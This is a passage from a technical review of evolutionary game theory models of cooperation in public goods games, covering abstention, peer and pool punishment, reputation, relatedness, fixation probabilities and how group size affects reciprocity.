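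Opting out brings little benefit. Over a full cycle, all three types earn σ on average, which is 1 in the example, while full cooperation would give 2. Hauert and colleagues concede that players end up no better off than if the public good had never existed. Abstaining helps more on a square lattice where neighbours play in groups of nine. With σ = 1, cooperators survive there at any r above 2, compared with about 3.9 when everyone must play. *Volunteering in Public Goods games*, a page on Hauert's own site, EvoLudo, reports that an experiment has confirmed the cycle.

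### Private punishers and a punishment fund

Abstaining matters more when it is combined with punishment. Sigmund and colleagues used the game in which contributions go only to others, so players get nothing back from their own contributions, even in a pair. They assumed that players always copy anyone with a higher payoff and that new strategies appear very rarely. Without punishment, the population spends a quarter of its time cooperating, a quarter defecting and half abstaining.

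They then added peer punishers, who contribute and fine each defector afterwards at their own expense. If everyone has to play, defectors win in the long run, because a few punishers among defectors bear ruinous costs. If players can abstain, abstainers displace the defectors. When a couple of punishers then start a game, they have nobody to punish, so they earn more than abstainers and take over. With population size Z, the long-run shares of contributors who do not punish, defectors, abstainers and peer punishers are in the ratio

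2 : 2 : 2 : Z + 2.

In a population of 100, peer punishers prevail about 94% of the time. They eventually lose out by chance to non-punishing contributors, who earn just as much when there are no defectors. Defectors then invade, abstainers replace them, and the cycle starts again.

Fining non-punishers makes almost no difference, because nobody can tell who they are until somebody defects. A punishment fund solves this problem because its supporters, called pool punishers, pay a fee G before the game. The fund can then fine everyone who has not paid, including people who contribute to the public good, and pool punishers eventually take over the population permanently. If contributors who skip the fee are not fined, they do better than pool punishers, who then prevail only a seventh of the time.

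In *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons*, Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues (2011) let peer punishers and pool punishers compete. Pool punishers win if the fund fines players who refuse to pay into it, and peer punishers win if it does not. Pool punishment lowers earnings because players pay into the fund even when nobody defects, which the paper sums up as "Efficiency is traded for stability." With r = 3, c = 1 and a fee of 0.7, pool punishers earn 1.3 each, while peer punishers would earn 2 and abstainers earn 1.

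These results depend on people being able to opt out, and the paper acknowledges that this limits where the model applies. For example, the model would not apply to a village's flood defences, because farmers cannot opt out of them as they could a fishing expedition.

### Less favourable assumptions

The punishers in the models above fine only people who have failed to contribute or to punish. In experiments, some people also punish those who cooperate, and allowing this changes the outcome. García and Traulsen studied an optional game in which contributors, defectors and abstainers can each punish any of the three types, which gives 24 strategies. At the strength of selection they focused on, contributors who punish only defectors were still the most common. But they shared the population with abstainers who punish others and defectors who punish abstainers, and no strategy dominated.

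*The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation* (García and Traulsen, 2012) mainly questions the usual assumption that a mutation can turn any strategy into any other with equal probability. An abstainer might well hesitate to join a risky game. If abstainers try joining only a hundredth as often as other players try something new, the ratio above becomes 2 : 2 : 200 : Z + 2. In a population of 100, everyone then abstains 65% of the time and peer punishers prevail only 33% of the time. In a population of 1,000, the punishers' share is still 83%, because replacing them by chance takes longer. The punishers' success thus depends on how often abstainers try joining, which the original models assumed.

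The same objection applies to reciprocity between pairs. García and Traulsen described each of eight strategies by its first move, its reply to cooperation and its reply to defection. When all mutations were equally likely, tit-for-tat was the most common strategy over a wide range of conditions. When a mutation could change only one of the three features, unconditional defection overtook tit-for-tat under much weaker selection, probably because the two strategies differ in two features and a single mutation can no longer turn a defector into a tit-for-tat player. In the larger punishment game, a similar restriction made abstainers who punish nobody much more common.

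### Turning a group problem into pair problems

A group can also discourage defection without fines if its members decide whom to help based on how each person behaves towards the group. This is a form of indirect reciprocity, in which people help those with a good reputation rather than those who have helped them. In a model that Karthik Panchanathan and Robert Boyd proposed in 2004, members first play a public goods game and then meet in pairs, where each can give up some payoff to help the other. They help only those in good standing, and a member who does not contribute to the public good loses that standing.

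In a group of ten with r = 3 and c = 1, a defector saves 0.7 by not contributing. If giving help costs 1 and receiving it is worth 3, the defector forgoes the net gain of 2 that members in good standing get from exchanging help. In a group of a thousand, the defector saves almost 1 but still forgoes 2. The deterrent does not weaken with group size because help is exchanged in pairs. There is also no second-order problem, since refusing to help a defector saves the refuser 1 and does not harm the refuser's standing.

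The system requires people to know each other's reputations. *Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour* points out, in its discussion of indirect reciprocity, that the effort of keeping track of everybody rises steeply with group size.

People also belong to several groups at once, and a good reputation in one may not count in another. *Indirect reciprocity undermines indirect reciprocity destabilizing large-scale cooperation* (Schnell and Muthukrishna, 2024) extends Panchanathan and Boyd's model to a population divided into local groups of equal size. Players can contribute to a local public good, to a global one that benefits everybody, or to neither. They then exchange help only within their local group.

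With one public good, reputation can still keep defectors out when players help only those who both contributed and helped others. With two public goods, one local and one global, local cooperation tends to displace global cooperation, even when global cooperation is more productive.

Suppose there are five local groups, and that a contribution of 1 yields 2 if it goes to the local good and 3 if it goes to the global one. If everyone contributes globally, each player's net payoff is 2. If one whole local group switches to its own good, its members receive 2 from that good and 2.4 from the other four groups' contributions, for a net payoff of 3.4, while everyone else's falls to 1.4. Once all five groups have switched, each player's net payoff is only 1. Each group therefore has the same incentive as a defector in a public goods game, and no reputation system applies between groups to deter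 it. A group would lose by switching only if the global good yielded more than five times as much as the local one, which here means more than 10 per contribution. This threshold rises in proportion to the number of local groups.

Schnell and Muthukrishna also considered what happens when only part of a local group switches. Suppose there are again five groups, the global good yields 5, mutual help is worth a net 1 and players err 5% of the time. Local cooperation then spreads if the local good yields more than 1 when the whole group switches, 1.95 when half of it does, and 3.85 when a quarter does. All three thresholds are below the global good's yield. Smaller groups of switchers need a higher local return to make up for the help they lose from their neighbours.

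Schnell and Muthukrishna compare the result to corruption and nepotism, in which people cooperate with family and friends at the expense of the wider society. The result depends heavily on the assumption that people exchange help only locally. If people often dealt with members of other groups, a bad reputation in the wider society would harm them more, and Schnell and Muthukrishna expect this to favour cooperation on a larger scale. The model also assumes that players always know each other's records, which is harder to justify for larger groups. Even where reputation protects cooperation, a single cooperator among defectors has nobody to exchange help with, so cooperation cannot spread from there.

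## Can cooperation start when it is rare?

Reputation, punishment and the stricter reciprocal rules can protect cooperation that is already common, but they do little to help the first few cooperators in a large group. Schonmann and Boyd (2016), in *A simple rule for the evolution of contingent cooperation in large groups*, argue that a theory of human cooperation must explain how it began as well as why it is stable. Reciprocity in groups is very rare among primates, so our ancestors probably started without it. Repeated play can stabilise almost any behaviour, including harmful behaviour, so showing that cooperation is stable does not explain why it evolved.

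### Why a lone reciprocator loses

Suppose a threshold reciprocator joins four defectors in a linear public goods game with r = 3 and c = 1. It contributes in the first round, gets 0.6 back and loses 0.4. Nobody else contributed, so it stops, and everyone earns 0 from then on. Its total loss is 0.4 however long the game lasts. Defectors in other groups earn 0, so selection removes the reciprocator.

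A longer game increases what reciprocators gain when enough of them meet, but does not make them meet more often. Joshi's critical mass is the share of reciprocators at which the gains from such meetings cover the first-round loss, and in a finite game it is always above zero. In an endless game the first-round loss disappears from the average payoff, so a lone reciprocator ties with the defectors around it and can become common by drift, much as extortioners did in the simulations of Hilbe and colleagues.

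Theorists have studied three things that could carry reciprocators past the critical mass in large groups: relatives, chance and frequent mutation.

### Relatives

Relatedness, R, measures how much more likely group members are to share a strategy, through common descent or copying, than they would be by chance. When reciprocators are rare, R is roughly the probability that another member of a reciprocator's group also reciprocates. In pairs, reciprocity can spread with very little relatedness. In the first section's example, tit-for-tat could spread among defectors once 4.8% of its players' meetings were with each other.

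Boyd, Schonmann and Vicente (2014) derived a formula for very large groups that exchange a few migrants each generation, in a manuscript with the same title as Schonmann and Boyd's paper. Reciprocators contribute in the first round and continue if at least a fraction q of the group contributed. A reciprocator who contributes almost alone has a negative payoff per round, v_0. When exactly a fraction q contributes, a reciprocator's payoff per round, v_q, is positive.

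The derivation starts with the make-up of a rare reciprocator's group. Under this kind of migration, the probability that at least a fraction q of the group reciprocates is

(1 − q)^(1/R − 1).

Most rare reciprocators have few others around them, so they earn about v_0 in the first round. In the remaining T − 1 rounds they earn something only if their group reached q. Groups that reach q mostly do so by a small margin, because larger fractions quickly become less likely, so the payoff in those groups is about v_q per round. Defectors earn practically nothing, since almost none of them share a group with a reciprocator. Reciprocators therefore spread if

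(T − 1) (1 − q)^(1/R − 1) v_q > −v_0.

Taking logarithms and solving for R gives the relatedness they need:

R = −ln(1 − q) / [ln((T − 1) v_q / −v_0) − ln(1 − q)].

The table applies this to payoffs of equal size, v_q = −v_0. The last column gives the share of reciprocators at which the population settles when games last 101 rounds, relatedness is just above the minimum, and a successful group gives every member a benefit twice the cost of contributing.

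| What reciprocators demand | R needed, 11 rounds | R needed, 101 rounds | R needed, 1,001 rounds | Share of reciprocators at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat in pairs | 8.3% | 1.0% | 0.1% | 100% |
| A tenth of a large group (q = 0.1) | 4.4% | 2.2% | 1.5% | about 7% |
| 40% of a large group (q = 0.4) | 18% | 10% | 6.9% | about 34% |
| 80% of a large group (q = 0.8) | 41% | 26% | 19% | 100% |

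Pairs that play ten times as many rounds need only about a tenth of the relatedness. In large groups, the required relatedness depends on the number of rounds only through its logarithm, so the same change lowers the requirement for q = 0.1 from 2.2% to 1.5%. The fraction that reciprocators demand has a much larger effect.

The formula depends on the fraction of the group that must contribute, not on group size, so cooperation can start as easily in a group of a thousand as in a group of a hundred if q, R and the payoffs stay the same. But the payoffs are unlikely to stay the same. In a large linear public goods game, v_q is c(rq − 1), which equals the lone contributor's loss only if r = 2/q, or 2.5 for q = 0.8 and 20 for q = 0.1. Lenient reciprocators therefore need little relatedness, but they also need a task that is worthwhile with only a few contributors.

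### Why earlier models were too pessimistic

In Boyd and Richerson's 1988 model, each companion's relatedness is independent of the others'. The share of reciprocators in a large group therefore stays close to the relatedness R, so a group with 40% reciprocators almost never forms if R is 7%.

Shared descent distributes relatives much less evenly. A reciprocator whose parent has just arrived from elsewhere has almost no relatives in the group, while one whose family has been there for many generations may share an ancestor with a large part of it. The average relatedness can be 7% even though most reciprocators have hardly any relatives in their group and a few have many.

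In their study of hunter-gatherers, Boyd and colleagues give a formula for this uneven distribution. The table uses it for R = 7% and reciprocators who demand that 40% of the group, themselves included, contribute.

| Group size n | Companions who must reciprocate | Chance if companions are independent | Chance with shared descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 of 9 | 1 in 48 | 1 in 19 |
| 20 | 7 of 19 | 1 in 5,100 | 1 in 72 |
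| 40 | 15 of 39 | 1 in 42 million | 1 in 196 |

The older assumption makes little difference in a group of ten but a very large difference in a group of forty. The two methods also give similar results when relatedness is very low.

Schonmann, Vicente and Caticha (2013), in *Altruism Can Proliferate through Population Viscosity despite High Random Gene Flow*, calculated the effect for groups of 20 without assuming that groups are very large. In their model, more successful groups produce more of the next generation's groups, and then a fraction of all individuals moves to randomly chosen groups. Each contribution costs the contributor 1 and gives the other members a total of 5. In a single round, contributors spread only if relatedness, R, exceeds 20%. This follows Hamilton's rule, which states that altruism spreads when relatedness exceeds the ratio of cost to benefit.

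If the game lasts 100 rounds and reciprocators keep contributing when 8 of the 20 members contribute, 6.4% is enough. The general formula gives about 10% here, which is too high because it leaves out the extra payoff in groups that exceed the threshold. Reciprocators who keep contributing when only 4 members contribute need 4.0%, or 2.4% if the game lasts 500 rounds. At 4.0%, about a third of each group can move away every generation, compared with about 9% in the single-round game.

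The rule that requires four contributors is odd, because four contributors lose by continuing if no one else contributes. Each gives up 1 per round and receives 0.79 from the other three. In randomly formed groups, these players would lose to defectors whatever their starting share. Among relatives they can still spread, because some end up in groups with many more than four reciprocators, where they gain a lot.

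### How much relatedness real groups have

Boyd and colleagues compared these requirements with genetic data. They modelled hunter-gatherer bands of 10 or 40 people drawn from a larger group with a common language. Two published estimates of relatedness within such language groups are about 1% and about 7%. By a simple calculation, relatedness settles near 2% in a group of 500 people that replaces 5% of its members with outsiders each generation through intermarriage.

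In bands of ten, reciprocators who keep contributing when at least three people contribute can spread from rarity at fairly low relatedness, provided that the game lasts more than about 100 rounds and contributions are productive enough. Boyd and colleagues consider these conditions plausible for food sharing but less so for warfare. In bands of forty, reciprocators who require ten contributors can spread from rarity at 7% relatedness, but at 1% they would need an unrealistic number of rounds. Reciprocators who continue only if 80% of the band contributes can spread from rarity only in small bands, and only if relatedness is around 10% and people interact about a hundred times.

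The outcome therefore depends heavily on a quantity that researchers know only roughly. Schonmann and Boyd give the number of rounds needed in large groups when payoffs are of equal size. For q = 0.1, this number falls from 174 to 12 as relatedness rises from 2% to 4%. At 7% relatedness, it rises from 18 for q = 0.2 to 887 for q = 0.4 and about 10,000 for q = 0.5.

These results also assume weak selection. Boyd and colleagues expect less cooperation if selection acts faster than people migrate between language groups. Individuals would then compete mainly within their own language group, where bands form roughly at random and reciprocators are no more likely than others to meet reciprocators.

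### Crowding

The manuscript formula assumes that a cooperative group can turn its success into descendants elsewhere. If the extra members stay at home, they crowd the group, and the crowding cancels part of the benefit. The published paper includes this effect through a number Q between −1 and 0. Reciprocators spread if

T > (−v_0 / V) [(1 − q)^(1 − 1/R) − 1], where V = v_q + Q [q v_q + (1 − q) u_q].

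Here u_q is a defector's payoff per round in a group that has reached q, so the second bracket is the average payoff in that group. A higher average increases growth and crowding, which lowers V. If V is zero or negative, no number of rounds is enough.

When Q is 0, the rule is almost the same as the one in the manuscript. Q is 0 if groups have a fixed size and compete to found new groups, and close to 0 if migrants leave a growing group much faster than crowding slows its reproduction. If crowding acts much faster than migration, Q approaches −1. Cooperative groups then grow until their members reproduce no faster than anyone else, and reciprocators lose because defectors in the same group do better.

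Schonmann and Boyd tested the rule in simulations of 100,000 groups with about 80 members each, of whom 5% migrated every generation. Reciprocators required a fifth of the group to cooperate and had a relatedness of about 11%. The payoffs per round were −0.5 for a lone reciprocator, 0.7 for a reciprocator in a successful group and 1 for a defector in one. Without crowding, the rule predicts that reciprocators need just over three rounds to spread. With mild crowding, in which a group 10% above its normal size has 1% fewer offspring per member, the rule predicts nine rounds, and the simulations gave 7.7. With crowding five times as strong, reciprocators could not spread however long the game lasted.

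### Why lenient rules bring only partial cooperation

Lenient rules among relatives lead only to a mixture with defectors, as do the softer rules that Joshi studied. For q = 0.1, about 7% of players in this mixture reciprocate, but most of them are in groups that fall short of the threshold, so fewer than 3% of all moves are contributions.

Strict reciprocators would do much better, but they cannot start without high relatedness. Schonmann and Boyd compare the lenient outcome to American public radio, which depends on donations from a small fraction of its listeners. They contrast it with warfare among the Turkana, East African herders who have no formal coercive institutions yet send virtually all their men to fight. They attribute participation on that scale to punishment, because a few punishers can start at low relatedness and make everyone else contribute.

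This conclusion fails if punishers need much higher numbers to be effective. Boyd and colleagues found that in bands of forty, punishers who required 80% of the band to join them were as unlikely to get started as equally strict reciprocators.

### Chance

In a finite population, random differences in who reproduces can take a rare type past its critical mass. Without selection, each of the Z individuals is equally likely to become the ancestor of the whole future population, so a single mutant's fixation probability is 1/Z. Selection favours a mutant's takeover if its fixation probability is greater than 1/Z.

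The one-third law applies to two-player games with a critical mass. In a large population under weak selection, a mutant's chance of taking over exceeds 1/Z if its critical mass is below one third. For tit-for-tat among defectors, substituting the critical mass formula gives w > 3c/(b + 2c). With b = 3 and c = 1, the game must last more than 2.5 rounds on average to meet this condition, whereas 1.5 rounds are enough to keep defectors out once tit-for-tat is common.

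The fraction one third comes from how long a mutant strategy spends at each frequency. Most new strategies die out after reaching only a few individuals, so payoffs at low frequencies influence the result in many more cases than payoffs at high frequencies. The gain function g(x) is the payoff advantage of cooperators when their share is x. In a large population, the correct average weights each value of g(x) by 1 − x. If g(x) is a straight line that rises through zero at x*, this average is positive exactly when x* is below one third.

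For groups, the same averaging gives a condition on the payoffs a_j and b_j. A single cooperator's chance of taking over exceeds 1/Z if

Σ (n − j)(a_j − b_j) > 0, summed over j from 0 to n − 1.

Kurokawa and Ihara (2009), in *Emergence of cooperation in public goods games*, and Gokhale and Traulsen extended the one-third law to groups by counting the gain from cooperating alone n times and the gain from being the last to join a fully cooperative group once. Lessard (2011), in *On the Robustness of the Extension of the One-Third Law of Evolution*, proved that the condition holds for a wide range of ways in which a population can reproduce, except when a few individuals sometimes produce a large share of all offspring.

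Suppose every member of a group receives a bonus B if all n cooperate, and cooperating costs c. Each of the n gains includes −c, and only the last includes B. The weights add up to n(n + 1)/2, so the condition becomes

B > c n(n + 1)/2.

| Group size n | Bonus for a lone cooperator's chance to exceed 1/Z | Bonus for cooperators to be likelier than defectors to take over | Largest critical mass at which a lone cooperator's chance still exceeds 1/Z |
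|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3c | 2c | 33% |
| 5 | 15c | 5c | 51% |
| 10 | 55c | 10c | 64% |
| 100 | 5,050c | 100c | 92% |

A population of cooperators resists a lone defector whenever B is greater than c, whatever the group size. If B is 20c in a group of ten, cooperation is stable, and cooperators are more likely to replace defectors than defectors are to replace cooperators. But a lone cooperator and a lone defector each have less than a 1/Z chance of taking over. Such a population would rarely change, although over a very long period it would spend more time cooperating than defecting.

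By contrast, if one volunteer can secure a benefit b for the whole group, that benefit has a weight of n instead of 1. A volunteer's chance then exceeds 1/Z if b is more than c(n + 1)/2, or 5.5c in a group of ten. If the task needed all ten to contribute, b would have to be ten times as large.

The bonus game also describes strict reciprocators, whose reward for landing in a perfect group is the T − 1 later rounds of full cooperation. In the linear public goods game, their chance of taking over exceeds 1/Z if

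T − 1 > (n − r)(n + 1) / (2(r − 1)).

For r = 3, the game must last more than 4 rounds in groups of five, about 20 in groups of ten and 2,450 in groups of a hundred. If the return per contribution is instead fixed at 0.6, the thresholds are 7 rounds in pairs, 4 in groups of five, 5.4 in groups of ten and 35 in groups of a hundred. In this second case, reciprocity is easier to start in groups of five than in pairs, an example of Kurokawa and Ihara's conclusion that larger groups can favour the emergence of cooperation under some conditions.

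In a population of 10,000, a mutant whose chance of taking over is slightly above 1/Z still fails about 9,999 times out of 10,000. The condition also applies only if selection is very weak compared with luck. Lessard's proof assumes that the strength of selection shrinks in proportion to 1/Z as the population grows. If selection is stronger, a type that gains only once it makes up half the population must first spread a long way against selection, which almost never happens in a large population.

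Local interaction improves cooperators' odds of taking over. Sheng and colleagues give the condition under which cooperators are more likely than defectors to take over when each player belongs to k groups of three in a large hypergraph. For the bonus game, B must exceed about 2.1c when k = 2 and 2.4c when k = 3, by their formula. This threshold approaches 3c, the value for random groups, as k increases.

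### Frequent mutation

The calculations for relatives and for chance consider one kind of newcomer at a time. If mutation is frequent enough, several kinds are present at once and can help or harm each other. In *Cooperation driven by mutations in multi-person Prisoner's Dilemma*, Eriksson and Lindgren studied how this affects groups of threshold reciprocators.

Their players could use any threshold from 0 to n. A threshold of 0 means unconditional cooperation, and a threshold of n means unconditional defection because a player has only n − 1 companions. Payoffs were averages over two-player games in which two cooperators earn 1 each, two defectors earn P each, and a defector facing a cooperator earns between 1 and 2 while the cooperator earns 0. The games had no end, and most simulations began with defectors only.

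P. Molander analysed such populations in 1992, assuming that selection is complete before the next mutation occurs. He found that over most of the range of P, the payoff when everyone defects, a population ends up in either a mixture of defectors and one kind of reciprocator or a state of full cooperation that drift can undermine. In the mixture, the share of reciprocators falls roughly in proportion to 1/n as the group size n grows, and the average payoff approaches P.

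Eriksson and Lindgren found that selection can be extremely slow to restore these mixtures after a disturbance. This happens when a player with k cooperating companions earns only slightly more than under mutual defection, where k is the threshold of the reciprocators in the mixture. Mutants with other thresholds then accumulate faster than selection removes them, and the population shifts from the mixture to a more cooperative state. In groups of six, increasing the mutation rate from 1 in 100,000 offspring to 1 in 1,000 widened the range of P that led to high cooperation.

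For some payoffs, the population cycled between cooperation and defection. A population without defectors cooperated for a long time while mutation slowly changed the proportions of the different thresholds. Defectors then invaded, and for a while the population consisted mostly of defectors and players who required two cooperating companions. Players who required all five companions to cooperate then became more common, and cooperation returned abruptly. The length of a cycle was roughly inversely proportional to the mutation rate.

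Larger groups were more sensitive to mutation. At a rate of 1 in 10 million, groups of three behaved as Molander's analysis predicts. Groups of five, seven and ten deviated noticeably, and the ranges of P that produced high cooperation became larger and more numerous. But the range near P = 1 where Molander had already expected cooperation narrows as groups grow. Whether a larger group cooperated more or less therefore depended on the exact payoffs.

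The starting mix still mattered. When groups of four began with the strictest reciprocators instead of defectors, cooperation lasted in most of the payoff range, including much of the range where a population that started with defectors had settled into a mixture with little cooperation.

Eriksson and Lindgren's first model treated the population as infinitely large. In *The effect of finite population size on the evolutionary dynamics*, they added random variation to both mutation and reproduction. Random mutation changed little, even in a population of 10,000. Random reproduction had a much larger effect because it affects everybody, while mutation affects only a few. For groups of six, the cycles persisted in a population of 100 million and became irregular in one of a million. In a population of 10,000, they broke down into irregular cycles alternating with longer-lasting mixtures of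 three or more strategies.

The games in these models never end, so a lone reciprocator loses nothing overall by its first contribution. Eriksson and Lindgren call the assumption of very long games the main limitation of their study. In finite games, mutation could still help if it kept reciprocators at the critical mass. It can do so in pairs, where tit-for-tat needs only about 0.5% of the population when b = 3, c = 1 and the game lasts a hundred rounds. Nowak's mutation rate of 1% per update could plausibly supply that many.

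In a group of five with r = 3 and a hundred rounds, strict reciprocators must make up 21% of the population before they can spread, which is more than mutation at such rates can supply. Reciprocators who keep cooperating as long as one other member does need only about 0.5%, because two contributors each get back slightly more than they put in. But they stop spreading once they reach about a fifth of the population.

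## Is it group size or the falling return per person?

When the number of players n in a linear public goods game increases, the multiplication factor r and the return per contribution r/n cannot both stay the same. Shank, Kashima and colleagues (2015), in *Dilemma of Dilemmas*, argue that this explains much of the conflict over group size. Some researchers keep r the same across groups, so r/n falls as the group grows, while others keep r/n the same, so r rises.

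### Three ways to enlarge a group

In cooperative hunting, an extra hour of one hunter's effort brings in about the same amount of meat however many hunters share it. If they share equally, each hunter's portion of that meat shrinks as the party grows. Economists call such a good rivalrous, because one member's consumption leaves less for the others. Here r stays fixed and the return per person, r/n, falls. With r = 3, a contribution of 1 returns 0.6 to the contributor in a group of five and 0.03 in a group of a hundred.

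Reviews on a website, an example from Shank and colleagues, work differently. One reader's use of a review takes nothing away from the next reader, so r/n stays fixed and r grows with the group. A review worth 0.6 to each reader is worth 3 in total to five readers and 60 to a hundred. Holding r/n fixed also favours large groups by raising the payoff from full cooperation. With r fixed at 3, each member of a fully cooperative group earns 2 whatever the group's size, but with r/n fixed at 0.6, each earns 2 in a group of five and 59 in a group of a hundred.

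Some goods fall between these cases because their benefit grows at first and then levels off. *Group size effects and critical mass in public goods games* (Pereda, Capraro and Sánchez, 2019) gives the example of a hospital that needs 50 litres of blood for 50 victims of an attack. Each litre up to the fiftieth can save a life, and further litres add nothing. *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas II. Curvilinear effect* (2015) argues that most real public goods roughly follow this pattern.

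Powers and Lehmann (2016), in *When is bigger better?*, explain that the benefit must eventually level off because a group's output also depends on things that extra helpers do not supply, such as space and food. They cite measurements on yeast in which growth rises with the glucose concentration to the power 0.15, so doubling the glucose speeds up growth by only about 11%. A fixed r/n is therefore realistic only over a limited range of group sizes. For example, the tenth review of a restaurant helps a reader much more than the thousandth. Hilbe and colleagues doubt that r can grow with the group at all in cases such as managing a common resource.

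### How patient the members must be

A simple repeated game separates the effect of group size from the effect of the return per person. In this game, every member follows the strictest reciprocal rule, so one failure to contribute ends cooperation for good. Everyone learns after each round whether all the others contributed, and nobody makes mistakes.

As long as nobody stops, each member earns (r − 1)c per round, or (r − 1)c/(1 − w) over a game that continues with probability w. A member who stops first receives a share of the other n − 1 contributions once, which is rc(n − 1)/n, and nothing afterwards. Stopping does not pay if

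(r − 1)/(1 − w) ≥ r(n − 1)/n, which simplifies to w ≥ (n − r)/(r(n − 1)).

For n = 2 this is the condition w ≥ c/b for tit-for-tat. In larger groups, w must still be at least the ratio of cost to benefit, where the cost is what a member loses by contributing, c(1 − r/n), and the benefit is what the member receives from everyone else's contributions, rc(n − 1)/n. The threat to stop for good is credible because, once everyone has stopped, a lone contributor only loses by starting again.

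The table gives the smallest w that sustains full cooperation. In the last column, r is 0.6n in groups of up to ten and stays at 6 in larger ones.

| Group size n | r = 3 | r/n = 0.6 | r rises to 6, then stays there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.33 | 0.007 | 0.16 |

With a fixed r, larger groups need more patience, but the requirement never exceeds 1/r. For r = 3, a game that lasts more than 1.5 rounds on average is long enough for a group of any size. With a fixed r/n, the requirement falls towards zero, because a defector loses the contributions of more and more people. In the last column, groups of intermediate size need the least patience. (That column assumes that every contribution counts equally. In the hospital example, one donor out of a hundred could stop without any effect, which makes the problem more like the threshold tasks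 discussed earlier.)

Group size alone therefore does not remove the cooperative equilibrium in this model, and neither does a falling return per contribution, provided that r stays above 1 and the game is likely enough to continue. But knowing that an equilibrium exists is little help in predicting how often a population reaches it. Stewart and Plotkin note that the folk theorems, a family of results on repeated games, guarantee that strategies able to enforce cooperation exist. They find it more informative to ask how often such strategies arise, how often they take over and how long they last.

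### What size still does

The most familiar effect of a larger group is that, if r is fixed, contributors get back less of their own contribution and so gain more by defecting in a single round. That gain can never exceed c, so most of the increase happens while groups are still small. If r/n is fixed instead, the gain does not depend on group size.

Stewart and Plotkin use this growing temptation to explain why cooperation is less robust in larger groups, but it cannot be the whole explanation. In *Integrating upstream and downstream reciprocity stabilizes cooperator-defector coexistence* (2025), contributions benefit only the other members, so contributors get no share of their own contribution in groups of any size. Yet the equilibrium share of reciprocators, who both pass on help they have received and help people with a good reputation, still falls as groups grow.

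Larger groups also reduce each member's influence over the others. How much this matters depends on how the others respond. Under the strictest rule one defection makes everybody stop, so a single member's influence is as large as it could be. Players who match the average contribution of the others respond much less. If one member of such a group withholds a contribution, each of the other n − 1 members gives 1/(n − 1) less in the next round. Together they withhold one contribution, which costs the defector rc/n, and slightly less in each later round. Adding up these losses shows that defecting does not pay if

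w ≥ (1 − r/n)(n − 1)/(n − 2 + r/n).

With r = 3, this requires a w of 0.44 in groups of five, 0.76 in groups of ten and 0.98 in groups of a hundred. If r/n is held at 0.6 as the group grows, the required w falls slightly, from 0.44 to 0.40. For players who match the average, then, the falling return per person causes nearly all of the rise in the required w. Fixing r/n does not help generous players in the same way, because the limit on their generosity, s > 1 − 1/(n − 1), depends on n but not on r. *Zero-Determinant strategies in repeated multiplayer social dilemmas with discounted payoffs* (2019) extends the theory behind that limit to games that may end. In those games, the continuation probability a player needs to control the others' payoffs depends on both the group size and the payoffs.

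All these calculations assume that members notice a single defection. If they can see only the group's total output, one missing contribution lowers it by 20% in a group of five and by 1% in a group of a hundred, whatever r is. If output also varies by a few percent for other reasons, members of the larger group cannot tell a defection from bad luck. Powers and Lehmann likewise argue that members of large groups respond less to an individual's past behavior, because information about individuals spreads imperfectly. They conclude that reciprocity alone cannot sustain cooperation in very large groups.

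Mistakes are another problem that remains when r/n is held constant. Under the strictest rule, the required w must be divided by (1 − ε)^n, the chance of an error-free round at error rate ε. With r = 3 and 1% errors, the required w rises from 0.33 to 0.89 in a group of 100, and no w is high enough in groups of more than 111. With r/n = 0.6, a group of 100 needs a w of only 0.018. But in both groups of 100, cooperation lasts fewer than 1.6 rounds on average, even if the game continues almost indefinitely, because the first mistake ends it.

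The same limit applies to more forgiving rules. With 5% errors, a group of fifty All-or-None players cooperates only 12% of the time no matter how high r is, because a higher r makes cooperation more stable but doesn't make mistakes rarer.

Finally, a larger random group is less likely to contain enough cooperators. In Joshi's game, this accounts for the entire rise in the critical mass of strict reciprocators. In the linear public goods game, the falling return also contributes. In ten-round games, the critical mass rises from 39% in groups of five to 70% in groups of ten if r stays at 3, and to 59% if r/n stays at 0.6. When the return per contribution does not fall, about two thirds of the rise between groups of five and ten remains, as does more than nine tenths of the rise between groups of five and a hundred. Relatedness could make suitable groups more common, but Powers and Lehmann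 point out that it also tends to fall as groups grow. Social insects avoid this because few individuals reproduce in each colony, however many workers it has. The effect of size reverses when a task needs a fixed number of contributors, since a larger group is then more likely to contain them.

### Sorting the models by what they hold constant

The models discussed so far can be compared more fairly once we know what each held constant as groups grew. The comparison should include two network studies that fixed neither r nor r/n, but found the smallest r at which cooperation does well for each group size. Wang and Su calculated this value under weak selection, and *Group-size effects on the evolution of cooperation* (2011) used simulations on a square lattice.

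| Model | Held constant as groups grow | What happens in larger groups |
|---|---|---|
| Joshi | Total benefit of a contribution | Strict reciprocity stays stable, but its critical mass rises |
| Hilbe and colleagues | r, at 2 or 2.4 | Generous strategies lose out and payoffs fall |
| Stewart and Plotkin | r | A smaller share of cooperative strategies is robust |
| Grujić and colleagues | Total benefit relative to cost | The stable mixture disappears at five players |
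| Pinheiro and colleagues | r/n, at 0.85 | All-or-None does well in groups of up to ten |
| Chen and colleagues | r/n, at 0.75 | Defectors eliminate generous players in groups of ten |
| Otsubo and colleagues | r/n, at 0.4, with a nonlinear payoff curve | Cooperation falls to about 5% in groups of sixteen |
| Peña and Nöldeke | Each member's benefit and, in the threshold example, the number of contributors needed | Critical mass and stable mixture both fall |
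| Wang and Su | Neither r nor r/n | The required r rises almost in proportion to n |
| *Group-size effects on the evolution of cooperation* | Neither r nor r/n | The required r can fall sharply |

The entry for Grujić and colleagues corresponds to a fixed r because their players pay a separate cost for each co-player, so the total cost of cooperating grows in proportion to its total benefit.

The return per person explains why Hilbe and colleagues found that All-or-None became less common in larger groups, while Pinheiro and colleagues found that it did well at every size. In a group of seven with r = 2.4, a player who defects once among All-or-None players gains 0.66c and then loses 1.4c in the punishment round. With r/n = 0.85, the same player gains 0.15c and loses 4.95c. All-or-None is stable in both cases, but the net loss from defecting is much larger in the second. Hilbe and colleagues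 make the same point about the two results.

This distinction also reconciles Takezawa's claim that reciprocity can evolve in groups of more than a hundred with the older view that it fails beyond about ten. Players who match the average contribution can deter defectors in very large groups if the return per person, r/n, stays high, but not if r stays fixed, because r/n then falls as the group grows.

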